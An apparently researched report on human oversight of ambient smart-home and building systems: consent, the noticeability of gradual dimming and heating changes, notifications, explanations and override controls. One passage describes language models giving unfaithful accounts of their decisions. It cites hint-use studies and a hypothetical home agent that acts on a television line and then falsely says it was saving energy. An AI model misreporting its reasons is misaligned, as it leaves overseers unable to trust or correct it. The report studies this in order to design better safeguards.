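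The exemption also protects only the householder. A company that stores the recordings or analyses them for its own purposes remains subject to the GDPR, even though it may have no contact with the guests who appear in them. It is less clear whether the exemption covers monitoring a paid nanny. An introductory passage of the GDPR describes household activity as having no connection to a professional or commercial one, so she could argue that monitoring her work doesn't qualify. National employment and privacy laws may protect her either way. A European employer would therefore be wrong to conclude, as some of the Jordanian employers did, that a gap in one law amounts to permission.

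Employers get no such exemption for their offices, but they don't necessarily need anyone's consent there either. The GDPR allows them to rely on a "legitimate interest", such as saving energy, if employees' interests and rights don't outweigh it. They must still tell people about the system and consider their objections.

### Sensors in two university buildings

In September 2022, Northeastern University in Boston decided to use sensors to measure how much people used the desks in one of its research buildings. David Luzzi, a senior vice provost, announced the plan in an email sent only to faculty, promising that the sensors would not identify anyone or report to anyone's supervisor. Graduate students told Silverman (*NU administration removes occupancy sensors in ISEC*) that the university then installed the devices under their desks on 26 September without their knowledge.

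The building housed the university's cybersecurity and privacy institute, and its students examined the sensors. Within hours, a PhD student called Xenia Dragon was using a radio to receive all their transmissions, which were unencrypted. Each desk also had an assigned occupant, so a signal that a desk was empty showed that a particular person was away. Another student found that the sensors' transmissions were interfering with his radio experiments. Some suspected that the university meant to make them share desks. A computer science professor asked whether the university might have got the information it wanted from door-lock records instead.

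Luzzi reportedly saw no need for the ethics review that normally applies to research on people. Inside Higher Ed relayed an account by the journalist Cory Doctorow, based on a transcript of meetings with students, in which Luzzi said the university was monitoring "heat sources" rather than people. This argument is weak when desks are assigned, because each heat reading can be linked to a named person.

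More than 250 people signed a letter of protest in under 24 hours. Students pulled the sensors off the desks and arranged them on a kitchen table to spell "NO!" Luzzi faced further criticism at a public meeting on 6 October, and that afternoon he announced that the university would remove all the sensors. Two days later, the provost promised not to reinstall them but maintained that they could not identify individuals. *It's Not Science, Just Surveillance (and it's Under Your Desk)* (von Hippel, 2022), a participant's account, dates the installation to 6 October, but the student newspaper gives an earlier date, which leaves time for the letter and the protests.

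The dispute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh concerned a more carefully designed system. Researchers there had developed Mites, sensors meant to support many applications in a building. *Mites* (2023) describes installing 314 of them in a fully occupied five-storey university building, with privacy and security protections built into the system. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that when staff and students moved into the new building in 2020, they found the devices, each about the size of a light switch, already on walls and ceilings and in private offices.

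Occupants objected that the researchers had installed the devices without their explicit consent. The researchers had taken steps to anonymize the data, but this did not end the concerns, according to Building Design+Construction's *Carnegie Mellon University's research on advanced building sensors provokes heated controversy*. Unlike Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon continued its project despite the objections.

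Both universities offered occupants anonymity, which reduces what can go wrong after sensors are installed, but the occupants objected to having had no part in the decision to install them. Northeastern's promise of anonymity also failed on technical grounds, though the Carnegie Mellon case suggests that even a serious effort to protect the data wouldn't have been enough.

The Northeastern students were also unusually well placed to object. There were hundreds of students, they could intercept the signals themselves, and they had professors on their side. A cleaner who worked in the building at night would have had trouble finding out what the devices were, let alone getting them removed.

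### Ways of asking, and their limits

Anyone setting up a system in a shared space can choose among several arrangements, which do different jobs.

| Arrangement | What it gives people | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the door | A warning before they enter | Give a choice to those who have to come in |
| Off switch in each room | A way to stop the sensing on the spot | Settle a disagreement between people in that room |
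| Guest mode | Less recording, or limited controls, during a visit | Help when the host forgets to turn it on |
| Periodic renewal | A fresh decision after circumstances change | Make refusal safe for someone who depends on the host |
| Collective agreement | Bargaining power before installation | Represent visitors, or satisfy those who were outvoted |

A notice that reads "Smart devices in use" is nearly useless to visitors, who need to know whether the room records sound, who can see the results and whom to ask to turn it off. Hosts can also give people this information when they invite them, while it is still easy to decline.

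An off switch should disconnect the microphone or camera, or cover the lens, so that people can see that it has worked. Albayaydh and colleagues recommend lens covers partly because they don't rely on the law. But an employer will notice a covered lens, so a maid who is afraid to object aloud may be just as afraid to cover it. Guest mode also depends on the host. The mother in Seattle wanted special rules for her nanny and had the software to apply them, but didn't set them up.

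Asking people to renew their agreement works better when something has changed than on a fixed date. A new occupant, an additional sensor or an update that adds a function gives people something to think about, while the same question every year does not. If nobody answers, the feature should turn off, because renewal is supposed to prevent the system from treating silence as agreement.

Collective agreement suits workplaces because asking employees one by one gives the employer most of the power and rarely gets everyone to agree. In Germany, an employer with a works council, which staff elect, needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The 250 signatures at Northeastern had a similar effect, but only after the sensors had been installed under the desks. A council's agreement still leaves some employees working around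 sensors they opposed, so the agreement should include a local off switch or some desks that the system doesn't cover.

A private home has no equivalent of a works council, and a live-in worker usually negotiates alone. If she can't realistically refuse, her signature on a consent form does little to protect her. Her employer can do more by limiting what requires her consent, starting by keeping sensors out of the room where she sleeps.

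## Making the system's actions noticeable

Someone who has agreed to an ambient system can object to a particular action only if they notice it. Many actions are easy to miss, even for people who are in the room. When a lamp fades over an hour, they can't see the earlier brightness to compare it with the current one. People who are busy notice less than people at rest, and people who are asleep or out notice nothing until later. A change can also look like something that happens anyway, such as a cloud passing over or a room warming up in the afternoon.

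Much of the evidence comes from research on saving electricity. On hot afternoons, when air conditioning strains the power grid, a large building can help by gradually dimming its lights and letting its rooms get warmer. Its managers want to know how far they can go before the staff mind. In *The Effect of Ramps in Temperature and Electric Light Level* (2006), Newsham, Donnelly and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of such changes, nine on light and eleven on temperature. All but one took place in laboratories.

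### How far light can fall

The detection threshold, the size of change at which people begin to notice, is about 20% for office lighting. Kryszczuk and Boyce asked 16 people to watch a black target on a white background and report any change. On average, they noticed once the light had fallen by about 20%, whether it fell quickly or slowly and whether or not they were doing mental subtraction. In a study by Shikakura and colleagues, 55 people missed changes of up to 8% when they had nothing to do and up to roughly 20% while doing office work. All the participants knew that the light might change, so people who don't expect it would probably miss more.

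Even with a threshold of 20%, some people may notice a smaller change. Agogino (2005), in *Intelligent Commercial Lighting*, cites an experiment in which half the participants could detect a fall of 15%. In an open-plan office, somebody will probably notice a change well before the typical employee does.

People also let lights dim considerably before they intervene. Tenner and colleagues had 20 people set their desk lighting to the level they liked, then dimmed it by 8% every three minutes. Participants intervened after the light had fallen by about 30% on average with the weakest of three lighting set-ups, and by about 60% with the strongest. In an earlier pilot study by Newsham's group, ten people who weren't expecting any dimming worked while the lights dimmed by 1% of full output every two minutes. They intervened after the light had fallen by 13% to 80%, and their satisfaction did not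 appear to suffer.

At that rate, lights that start at full output take 40 minutes to fall by 20% and 100 minutes to fall by half. Lights that start at half output fall by 20% in only 20 minutes, because each step is a larger share of the remaining light. Newsham and colleagues conclude that people won't detect even a 50% reduction from typical office lighting if the light falls by less than 10 lux a minute. A typical office desk gets about 500 lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface, so it could lose half its light in a little under half an hour. The 50% figure is less certain than the 20% threshold, because the studies of very slow dimming recorded when people reached for the control, and some of them may have noticed earlier without minding.

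### The dispute about temperature

Newsham and colleagues say in the review's summary that people are unlikely to detect a temperature rise of about 1.5°C over two to three hours. Griffiths and McIntyre had found otherwise in 1974. They varied the temperature around 23°C while 32 people, who weren't expecting it, rated their comfort every hour for six hours. Participants detected the change even at the slowest rate, 0.5°C an hour, which amounts to 1.5°C in three hours. Newsham and colleagues are therefore more cautious in their conclusions, where they say that such a drift "may be detectable" but is likely to be acceptable.

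Hensen's *Literature Review on Thermal Comfort in Transient Conditions* (1990) found good evidence that when the temperature changes by less than 0.5°C an hour, people experience it much as they would a steady temperature. This is compatible with the 1974 result, because someone can feel that a room has become warmer without finding it any less comfortable than a room that has been that warm all day. Comfort is enough for a building manager who wants to avoid complaints, but for oversight it matters whether people can tell that something has changed.

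Studies of faster temperature changes are inconclusive. Wyon and colleagues let eight people reverse a temperature change of 0.5°C a minute whenever they felt too hot or too cold. The typical swing was 9.2°C while they were doing calculations and 5.6°C while they rested. Skin takes time to warm up, so people may not feel the extremes of a rapid swing. Hensen also reports a later criticism that the room's surfaces changed temperature much more slowly than the air, so the participants were exposed to a smaller swing than the thermometer recorded. The finding that people allowed larger swings while working than while resting has better support, and is consistent with the results for light.

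### An afternoon in a test office

Newsham and colleagues then tried both changes together. They recruited 62 people through a temporary-employment agency to spend a day doing office tasks in a laboratory with cubicles. After lunch, for half of the participants, the researchers dimmed the lights over the desks by 2% of full output a minute, down to 15%, and let the air warm by about 1.5°C over two and a half hours. The other lights stayed on.

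Later that afternoon, participants rated how much change they had noticed, using 0 for none, 1 for a small change and 2 for a large one. For light, the average was 0.59 among people whose lights had dimmed and 0.52 among the others. For temperature, the averages were 0.93 and 0.78. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 31 people in each group the experiment could have missed a small difference.

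People in the comparison group may have been reporting real changes, since the office had two small windows and warmed up a little in the afternoon anyway. But their answers show that occupants can notice a change without knowing whether the system caused it.

The effects on work and mood were mixed. The group with the dimmed lights was more satisfied with its own performance (2.62 against 2.17 on a scale up to 4) and sped up more at rating magazine articles. It also began to persist longer with an impossible anagram, while the other group began to give up sooner. Away from the windows, people in the dimmed group improved more on a memory test but became more distracted by temperature as the afternoon went on, while their counterparts became less distracted. Near the windows, the dimmed group's reactions to an on-screen prompt improved less. People there also solved fewer anagrams and took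 longer to rate job applicants, but those results include work from before lunch, so the dimming can't fully explain them.

The office was also slightly too cool in the morning, so the extra warmth brought people closer to a neutral temperature. People might have liked the same rise much less in a room that was already warm.

### Changes designed to go unnoticed

Together, the studies suggest that a system can cut the light by a fifth and raise the temperature by a degree or more without giving most people a reason to object, even if they have a dimmer switch within reach and permission to use it.

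Agogino asked facilities managers which kind of automatic dimming they would want from a lighting controller. Of the nine whose answers she tabulated, six chose dimming that staff would not detect. She stated in the questionnaire that most people cannot detect a slow reduction of 30%, although according to her report's summary, about half do.

Managers can avoid complaints about dimmed lights by explaining the dimming as well as by concealing it. Akashi, Neches and Bierman found that 80% of participants accepted a reduction in light of up to 20%, but among people inclined towards saving energy, 80% accepted up to 54%. Newsham and colleagues conclude that people accept dimming better if they know why it matters, and also if they don't know it is coming. A manager who looks only at complaints therefore has no reason to prefer openness. But an employee with poor eyesight who is struggling to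 read can turn the light back up only if she realises it has been dimmed.

### Seasonal Savings

Nest thermostats make gradual changes of this kind. Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* says the feature shifts a household's temperature schedule by a fraction of a degree a day, usually by about 2°F (1°C) in total. The largest changes usually come while people are asleep or away, so they "may never even notice".

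Customers have to opt in to Nest's Seasonal Savings feature. SoCalGas' *Advice No. 5204* (2017) described an invitation on the thermostat when the California gas company offered the feature that year. In the pilot the winter before, customers could also enrol through an app or by email, and a single "yes" was enough, as a Nest manager explained in American Gas' *Automated program makes efficiency easy*. Nest kept the invitation when it made the feature free for users in the US and most of Canada, according to Engadget's *Nest makes its Seasonal Savings program free for all thermostat users*.

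While the feature is adjusting temperatures, a yellow gear with a leaf appears on the thermostat and in the Nest app. The app's history marks each altered temperature with a gold ring, and the owner gets another notice when the adjustments end. With the invitation, Google gives the owner four kinds of notice, more than most of the systems described so far provide.

According to an independent evaluation, Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017), about 80% of customers who received the offer accepted it, but more than a fifth of the enrolled customers surveyed did not recall enrolling. Some may have forgotten, and in other homes a partner or housemate may have accepted without mentioning it. Among customers who had not accepted, more than half did not recall turning the offer down.

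According to the evaluation, the feature is based on the theory that people can't perceive small adjustments. However, among respondents who remembered enabling it, 58% in summer and 55% in winter said they had noticed temperature changes, and about a third said their homes had become less comfortable. People may miss a slow adjustment as it happens but still feel the result when they get up on a cold morning.

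| | Overrode some or all changes, summer | Overrode some or all changes, winter |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a temperature change | 70% | 79% |
| Did not notice one | 35% | 34% |

Noticing and overriding are clearly correlated, but the survey can't show that one caused the other, because people who often adjust their thermostats also have more chances to spot a change. Only 5% to 7% of enrolled customers answered the survey, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. The evaluators also did not ask a comparison group whether its homes had felt different. In the Canadian test office, people reported changes even when nobody had dimmed their lights.

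The company's own trial had more reassuring results. *Seasonal Savings* (Nest Labs, 2013) reports that 86% of respondents said they had felt in control the entire time. But they were volunteer testers of Nest products, and the survey went only to people who had completed the adjustment period. Feeling in control is also weak evidence of oversight when the changes are meant to go unnoticed, because people who don't notice them have no reason to feel they have lost control.

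The notices have gaps too. Google says that a person with several thermostats has to select "Enable" only once. In *How do I know if I'm enrolled in seasonal savings?*, a customer with two homes, posting as Klrezz1973, could not tell whether the second was enrolled. The history is in an app that a guest or a child is unlikely to have. For Nest Renew, another energy programme, Google says it emails enrolled customers before each seasonal adjustment, typically three times a year. That works because each adjustment is a separate event. With a shift of a fraction of a degree a day, there is no obvious time to send a message, so the designer has to choose one.

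### Which signals people see

| Signal | Who can notice it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator light | Anyone facing it | Easy to overlook or misread |
| Sound or speech | Anyone within earshot | Interrupts people who don't need it |
| Phone notice | Whoever has the app | Leaves out guests and competes with other messages |
| Display on the device | Anyone who uses it or walks past | No help in another room |
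| Change in the room's lighting | Anyone in the room who can see | Has no obvious meaning |
| Daily summary | Usually the account holder | Often too late to reverse the action |
| History log | Anyone with access who looks | Gives nobody a reason to look |

Indicator lights are cheap and common, but people often miss them. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested the light that comes on beside a laptop's camera when it is recording. They told 98 participants that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer, and switched the camera on for ten seconds while the participants read, wrote, played a game or watched a video. Afterwards, 28% mentioned the light or the camera without prompting, and 45% picked out the light from a list of possible events. When participants filled in a paper form in front of the same laptop, nobody mentioned it unprompted and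 only 5% picked it from the list.

The recordings suggest that people see such a light at once or not at all. About half of the participants looked at the camera during the computer task, all within four seconds. Even among the 44 people who reported the light, 20 did not report that the camera had recorded them. In a separate online survey by Portnoff and colleagues, 19 people said their camera light had once come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 of them put this down to normal behaviour or human error.

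Adding symbols that filled the screen helped a great deal, with 93% of participants noticing during computer work and 59% during paperwork. An ambient system seldom has a screen in front of the person it affects, and a light on a ceiling sensor is probably even easier to miss than one at eye level.

Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere. Haesler, Wendelborn and Reuter (2023) note that sounds and flashing lights catch attention instantly, while people may take time to notice a silent phone notification. *Exploring Non-Urgent Smart Home Notifications using a Smart Plant System* (Voit, Weber and colleagues) cites a study in which people saw only 62% of the phone notifications they received. It also cites research that found sound and vibration the easiest signals to perceive, but sound too annoying for everyday use.

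Voit and colleagues put plants in people's homes for eight weeks, with watering notices shown either on a phone or as coloured lights on the pot. Participants preferred the lights on the pot, and they preferred a signal that appeared only when the plant needed something to one that showed its condition all the time. An earlier survey had found that people preferred to get smart-home notices on their phones, so what people ask for in a questionnaire may differ from what suits them at home.

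The system could also signal its actions through the room's lighting. In Voit's *The attention Kitchen*, 24 people cooked while notices arrived on the objects around them, on a phone or through the room's lighting, and they found the lighting least disruptive. *Push or Light* (2025) compared a phone notice with dimmed lights as a prompt to stand up. Participants stood up slightly more often with the dimmed lights, 1.4 times on average against 1.2, but 10 of the 15 found the lights uncomfortable, against 3 for the phone. Dimming would also be a confusing signal in an office where the system dims the lights to save power.

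### How notices lose their effect

People stop paying attention to signals that rarely matter. Haesler and colleagues cite research showing that false alarms and frequent exposure make people less responsive to warnings. Voit and colleagues list "notification blindness" among the problems that designers of home notices need to address. A household that gets 20 notices a day and wants to reverse one action a month receives about 600 notices for every one it needs.

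It is harder to tell how fast attention fades. The webcam sessions lasted an hour at most, so they measured a first encounter with an unexpected light. The seven participants in *Designing Ambient Notification Devices to Mitigate Stress* lived with their devices for only four days, and even then the devices made them less aware of notifications than their phones did. Results from the first week are therefore likely to overstate how noticeable a signal will remain, and operators should check again after a month or two.

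### Choosing a signal

The choice depends on how soon people need to know, whether they can undo the action, and who is there.

1. Work out the last moment at which an objection would still help. For sprinklers this is before the water starts, while for a dimmed light it may be any time that afternoon. If nobody can reverse the action, the notice has to come first, with enough time to respond.
2. List everyone who will feel the effect, and cross out the signals that can't reach them. A message on the owner's phone does nothing for the babysitter, and a chime does nothing for someone who is deaf.
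3. If people have only seconds or minutes, use sound together with words, spoken or on a display in the room. If they have hours, a light or message on the control they would use to reverse the action is usually enough. Leave the rest for a daily summary.
4. Judge slow changes by their total. A system could send a notice whenever the temperature setting has moved by 1°C, or the light by 15%, since the last notice, even if each step was too small to mention.
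5. State what changed and how to undo it, as in "Lights 20% lower until 5 pm. Press to restore." People who want the reason can then ask for it.
6. Record every action in a log that everyone affected can consult, including actions too minor to announce.
7. After a few weeks, remove or combine the notices that people ignore, unless they concern danger.

A designer following these steps would favour a chime and a short spoken message a few minutes before the Arizona thermostat switches to "away". The sound would bother nobody in an empty house, and anyone who heard it would know that the thermostat was wrong to treat the house as empty. A quieter signal would be needed only for the hours when people might be asleep.

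## Answering the question "why did it do that?"

A family is halfway through dinner when the lights go out. Someone waves an arm at the motion sensor and nothing happens, so a parent gets up and turns the lights back on at the wall. The obvious question, "Why did it do that?", can mean several things.

| Question | Possible answer | What it helps people do |
|---|---|---|
| Which device or program acted? | A rule in the lighting app | Know where to look |
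| What did it sense? | No movement for 15 minutes | Check whether the reading was right |
| What rule or prediction did it follow? | A room without movement is empty | Judge whether the guess was reasonable |
| Why didn't it do something else? | The sensor faces the door, so it missed the waving arm | Learn what the system can't detect |
| How do we stop it happening again? | Turn the rule off between six and nine | Prevent a repeat |

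The parents probably care most about the last question, but they can't answer it without answering the others. If a schedule turned the lights off and they lengthen the motion sensor's delay instead, the lights will go off again while they eat tomorrow.

### One dark room, four possible causes

The motion sensor is an obvious possible cause, because people hardly move while they sit and eat. Or somebody may have set a schedule in June that turns the lights off at 8:15 pm, then forgotten about it. The assistant's app may have a routine that turns everything off when the father's phone leaves the house, and the phone is in the car his son just borrowed. Or the home may have a language-model agent that the mother asked that morning to keep the electricity bill down, and it could have turned the lights off when the price of power went up.

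All four causes look the same to the people at the dinner table, and the evidence is scattered. The lamp's history may show only that it received a command to turn off at 8:15. The sensor's readings are in one app and the lamp's schedule is in another. The agent's decision may be recorded only as a line in a chat history. The routine is on the father's account, which he normally opens on the phone that is now in the car.

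Even someone with access to every record can pick the wrong cause. Suppose the sensor reported an empty room at 8:14 and the schedule ran at 8:15. If one device's clock is two minutes slow, the recorded times don't show which came first. Two rules may also do the same thing, so removing one changes nothing. The trigger may even be in another room, as in the *SMH-Bench* rule that makes a hall light depend on movement in the kitchen.

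Tracing becomes much easier if each command carries a reference to whatever triggered it, so that the lamp's history leads back to the routine, and the routine's history to the phone. This works only if every product in the chain passes the reference on. Avdic and Vermeulen's participant, who couldn't tell whether an update had changed his speaker or his lights, had no such references to follow.

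### Whether reasons improve understanding

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran a controlled study with more than 200 people to test whether explanations helped them understand a context-aware system. Participants saw examples of the system's decisions with different kinds of automatic explanation, then took a test of their understanding. A "why" explanation gave the conditions that had led to a decision, while a "why not" explanation gave the conditions that had ruled out a different one. People who got "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more, while those who got "why not" explanations understood it less well but still performed adequately. This may be because people need an extra step to turn a reason for something that didn't happen into a rule.

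Those participants were studying examples for a test. Office workers with jobs to do learned much less in *How it Works*, a 2007 field study. Tullio, Dey and colleagues put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen showed a software estimate of whether the manager was free to be interrupted, on a scale from red to green. The software had learned to make these estimates over three months from the manager's hourly reports and from signals such as typing, mouse movements and sound. The researchers then repeatedly interviewed eight of the managers' staff over six weeks about how they thought the software worked. For half of them, the screen also listed up to three of the inputs behind the current estimate.

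The staff got better at judging what the system sensed, mainly because they named fewer incorrect inputs. The number of correct inputs they named stayed at about two. Some of their reasoning was poor even when it gave the right result. One person ruled out cameras because they would be "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the screen hadn't changed after a conversation in the manager's office, although sound was important to the estimates for all four managers.

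The participants' ideas about how the system turned these inputs into an estimate barely changed. One participant, who was in the group that saw the inputs, believed throughout that the manager was setting the colour by hand from inside the office, and took the inputs to be her justification for the colour. When the screen showed red although the manager was free, the participant assumed she had finished her work but not yet pressed the key.

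Listing the inputs made no significant difference to either group's understanding, though with four people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. It also didn't address this participant's question. Someone who is wrong about who or what is acting will interpret any list of sensor readings to fit that mistake, and then complain to the wrong person. An explanation should therefore begin with what acted, even if that seems obvious.

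The staff did notice one important weakness, which they often brought up in interviews. The software couldn't detect whether a manager was in the room, so a screen could go green outside an empty office. A plain statement of what the system can't detect would probably have been more useful to them than the list of inputs.

### Explanations that persuade

People with a hybrid heat pump have a lot to ask about. The pump draws heat from outside and warms a home slowly, so the system may start hours before anyone gets up. The system can also switch to gas, or shift its electricity use away from peak hours.

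Skrebe and Stumpf (2017), in *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, asked 14 people to imagine living with a smart heating system. In one scenario, they woke at five in the morning in a warm room with the pump humming. The explanation was that the system was preheating for the next period in the schedule and usually needed two hours. Nine people still wanted to lower the target temperature to stop it. In another scenario, the system preheated to avoid a period of peak demand, and all the participants were happy with this once they saw the benefit. One participant in the study said, "Everything can be forgiven if you have received an explanation." Skrebe and Stumpf concluded that explanations need to give the benefit as well as the action, though participants may simply have been less willing to accept a hot bedroom at five in the morning.

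That is encouraging for a heating company, but not necessarily for oversight, because a convincing explanation can also lead someone to give up an override they had good reason to make. The two scenarios in which the system delayed or stopped the heating came with a £5 rebate, so people who accepted the cold may have been responding to the money.

In *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues openly wanted users to intervene less. They divided 60 people into four groups, who saw simulated heating decisions with no explanation, with text, with a graph, or with both. Explanations, especially in text, improved how well people could describe what the system was doing, but did not change how well they thought they understood it or how much they trusted it.

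People who felt that they understood the system trusted it more, whether or not they were right. The correlation between trust and the feeling of understanding was about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. A company that asks customers only whether they feel informed therefore can't tell if its explanations help them understand the system.

People without explanations paid more attention to whether the system was predictable, while people with explanations considered what it was doing and whether they agreed. This difference was good for oversight, because the decision to override a system depends on whether the person agrees with what it is doing. The message that Stumpf and colleagues designed also put a button for editing the schedule directly below the reasons, so a person who disagreed could change the schedule immediately.

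Giving reasons might also change who gets the blame. In *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances*, Kianzad, Kim and colleagues showed 15 people videos of a voice-controlled washing machine that failed to get clothes clean. In different versions, the machine chose the programme itself, offered options, offered options with reasons, or carried out the user's command. Participants ranked the versions by how accountable the machine was for the failure.

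The 2021 paper found no statistically significant difference in how accountable people held the machine when it gave reasons and when it didn't (p = 1.0), although the paper's summary suggests that giving reasons made people hold it less accountable. The paper showed more clearly that people held the machine least accountable when it had only followed orders. One participant did argue in an interview that a failure would be the user's fault because the machine had explained the consequences beforehand. That argument is much weaker for an ambient system, since the people at dinner did not choose anything.

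### When people look for an explanation

For *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave 18 people in ten English households a radiator valve and an app called Squid for seven weeks in early 2023. Squid learned how warm people liked a room at different energy prices. The researchers deliberately kept the method simple, using a straight line to relate price to temperature for each part of the week. The app showed that line, a gauge of the person's sensitivity to price, a log of every event, and a page with four interactive charts of what the software had learned.

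People rarely opened the charts. After three weeks, they ranked six features from 6 (most used) to 1 (least used). Everyone gave the panel for changing the temperature a 6, while the log averaged 2.2 and the page of charts came last with 1.5. One man found "four graphs for a radiator" a bit too much. Some people who did look at the charts mistook the shaded band around the line for their own comfort zone, when it showed the software's uncertainty.

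The researchers then interfered with the heating by planting 40 false temperature settings at a time or tripling the energy prices that the software received. They offered each household £10 for every attack it diagnosed. The log became one of the most used features, while the charts remained the least used. One father had already said of the log, "you go to this to find out what went wrong".

So people mostly want an explanation when something has gone wrong, and by then they have skipped the material that would have helped them understand it. Skipping it isn't unreasonable. In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, 21 people interviewed about intelligent software in everyday use tended to expect more trouble than benefit from looking at explanations. Other households would probably read even less than the Squid households, which had unusual reasons to look, including training, money and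 a warning that attacks would come. Most of the Squid participants were also highly educated, and nearly all the households came through the researchers' personal networks.

The explanations helped some of the people who used them. One woman saw a temperature of about 15°C and suspected an attack. She checked the chart, found that the software would choose 15°C when energy cost about 30p a unit, and correctly decided that nothing was wrong. She could still have overridden the setting if she was cold, but she would have been correcting a rule she disliked rather than looking for a fault.

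In some of the attacks, the researchers hid the false settings from the log, though the effects were still visible elsewhere in the app. The same woman said she wouldn't consider an event an attack if she saw nothing in the log. People are likely to treat a log as complete, so a missing entry can mislead them more than a vague one.

In the price attacks, the software followed its usual rule but used false prices. Several people missed these attacks because they were looking for odd settings or a gauge in the wrong position. An explanation that gives only the rule, such as "cooler because energy is expensive", would make such a fault look normal. Including the price the software used gives the reader a chance to see that it is absurd.

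### On request, or in passing

Vermeulen (2009) let people ask an interactive room "why" and "why not" questions. A "How can I…?" button then took them from the answer to the controls, so they didn't have to search for the right setting. Initial tests suggested that the questions were easy to use, but the only participants were five researchers.

Answers given on request arrive when people want them and can be as long as the problem requires. They don't help someone who hasn't noticed anything, or a guest who doesn't know the room can answer questions. The alternative is to put a few words of explanation where people will see them anyway, as Yang and Newman proposed after studying the Nest.

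Answering "why did it do that?" might take only a few words. If the Arizona thermostat's display had read "no movement seen for two hours" as well as "away", the developer would have learned in passing that the sensor couldn't detect him at his desk.

A button's label can do the same. Squid's participants generally knew that the software learned from their adjustments, but some forgot this while making one. Squid's button was labelled "Save", while that of an earlier system, SmartThermo, was labelled "Save & Learn". McAreavey and colleagues thought the longer label might have reminded people that they were also changing later temperatures, but didn't test this.

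A short explanation can give only the usual cause, and people will stop reading it if it never changes. It therefore makes sense to show one line next to the control and let people open a longer answer, then the full log. Stumpf and colleagues arranged their heating messages much like this, with short text first and the graph on request. None of these studies compared the two approaches in the same homes, so the case for combining them rests on what each one leaves out.

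### When a language model gives the reason

Asking an assistant why the lights went off is much easier than checking four apps. A language model will nearly always give a fluent answer, even when it lacks the information to give a true one. If the lights went off on a schedule that the model can't read, it may offer the most likely reason instead, such as a lack of movement in the room. The family will then adjust a motion sensor that was working correctly.

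The answer can also be false when the model made the decision itself. The model generates its explanation afterwards from the conversation and whatever records it can read, so the explanation is not a direct record of the calculation behind the decision. For example, a mother might ask a home agent to save energy one morning, and the agent might later turn off the lights because it picked up a television character saying "lights out". When asked why, it might say that it was saving energy, which would be plausible but wrong.

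Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

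Companies have since replaced these models, and neither test took place in a home. But a good decision is still no reason to assume that the model's account of it is accurate. A high score on *SMH-Bench*, for example, isn't evidence that a model would explain its decisions accurately afterwards.

The safest approach is to take the facts from the event log and let the model do no more than put them into words. Squid's log messages came from fixed templates with blanks for details such as the price and temperature. Templates make dull reading, but they can't invent a motive. A designer who wants more natural answers can keep most of that protection:

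1. Record each action when it happens, with the time, the device, the source of the command, the sensor readings and the version of the rule. If a language model made the decision, save the instructions and data that it received and the command that it sent.
2. Give the whole chain of events one reference number, so that software can connect the lamp's entry to the routine and the phone.
3. Have the model answer from those entries alone, and have a separate program check that every device, time and cause in the answer matches one of them. If an answer fails, show the plain template.
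4. Keep records apart from guesses. An honest answer might be: "The assistant turned off the lights at 8:15, just after the microphone picked up 'lights out' from the television. There is no record of why it treated this as a request."
5. If the entry is missing, give the answer as "cause unknown" and show where the records stop.

Someone who doubts the answer can test it by changing the supposed cause and running the decision again. With an ordinary rule, one repeat is usually enough. If the lights stay on when the sensor registers movement, the sensor mattered. A language model may decide differently on the same input, as one did with most of the clips in *PromptShield Home*, so one repeat proves very little and the test needs many runs with the television's words and many without them.

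A complete answer can also reveal too much. "The lights went off because Tom's phone left the house at 8:14" may be useful to Tom's father, but it also tells a dinner guest, or anyone else who asks, when Tom went out. The guest only needs to know that a routine turned off the lights and which switch turns them back on.

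## Providing controls that stop or reverse an action

A dinner guest who finds the right switch can turn the light back on, but the automated routine that turned it off may do so again before the meal ends. Whether the switch is enough depends on whether the guest wants light for a moment, for the rest of the meal or every evening. People can override an ambient system in five ways.

| Override | What the person does | Example | Where it falls short |
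|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse beforehand | Declines an action before it starts | Skipping tomorrow's automatic temperature change | Works only if the system gives notice |
| Stop | Halts an action that is under way | Stopping a blind on its way down | May leave the blind halfway |
| Undo | Restores the earlier state | Turning the lights back on | Can't dry a carpet after the sprinklers have run |
| Pause | Suspends the automation for a set time | No automatic dimming until nine o'clock | The automation starts again, perhaps unnoticed |
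| Switch off | Disables a function until someone turns it back on | Disabling a thermostat's away feature | Loses the useful actions along with the unwanted ones |

If a product lacks one of these controls, people use another that fits less well. The developer in Arizona, for example, needed to pause his thermostat's away feature for only a few hours, but he turned it off altogether.

Undoing an action takes time when the system controls something that changes slowly. A person can restore the old thermostat setting in a second, but a house that has been warming for two hours may take a long time to cool. An undo button is therefore more useful the earlier people learn of the change.

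A pause also needs a rule for when it ends. On ecobee thermostats, a manual change can last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change or indefinitely, according to Kane and Sharma's *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019). A two-hour change may expire in the middle of a film, and an indefinite one may keep the heating on through a two-week holiday. When a manual change expires, the thermostat changes the temperature without anyone asking, so the household needs a notice then too.

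### Where the control sits

A control can be on the device itself, in its maker's app, in a central hub that runs products from several makers, or with a remote operator such as a power company. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (*Control in Context*, 2026) surveyed 43 people who each owned at least four smart devices, and interviewed eight of them, about how they choose among the options within the home. People with more devices used hubs such as Google Home or Amazon Alexa more, mainly for convenience, but hardly anyone used only one kind of control.

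In the survey, 65% of respondents said a device had not worked as intended, and 28% said they had had repeated trouble. A third reported lost connections, 23% misunderstood voice commands, and 21% devices that failed to do the right task.

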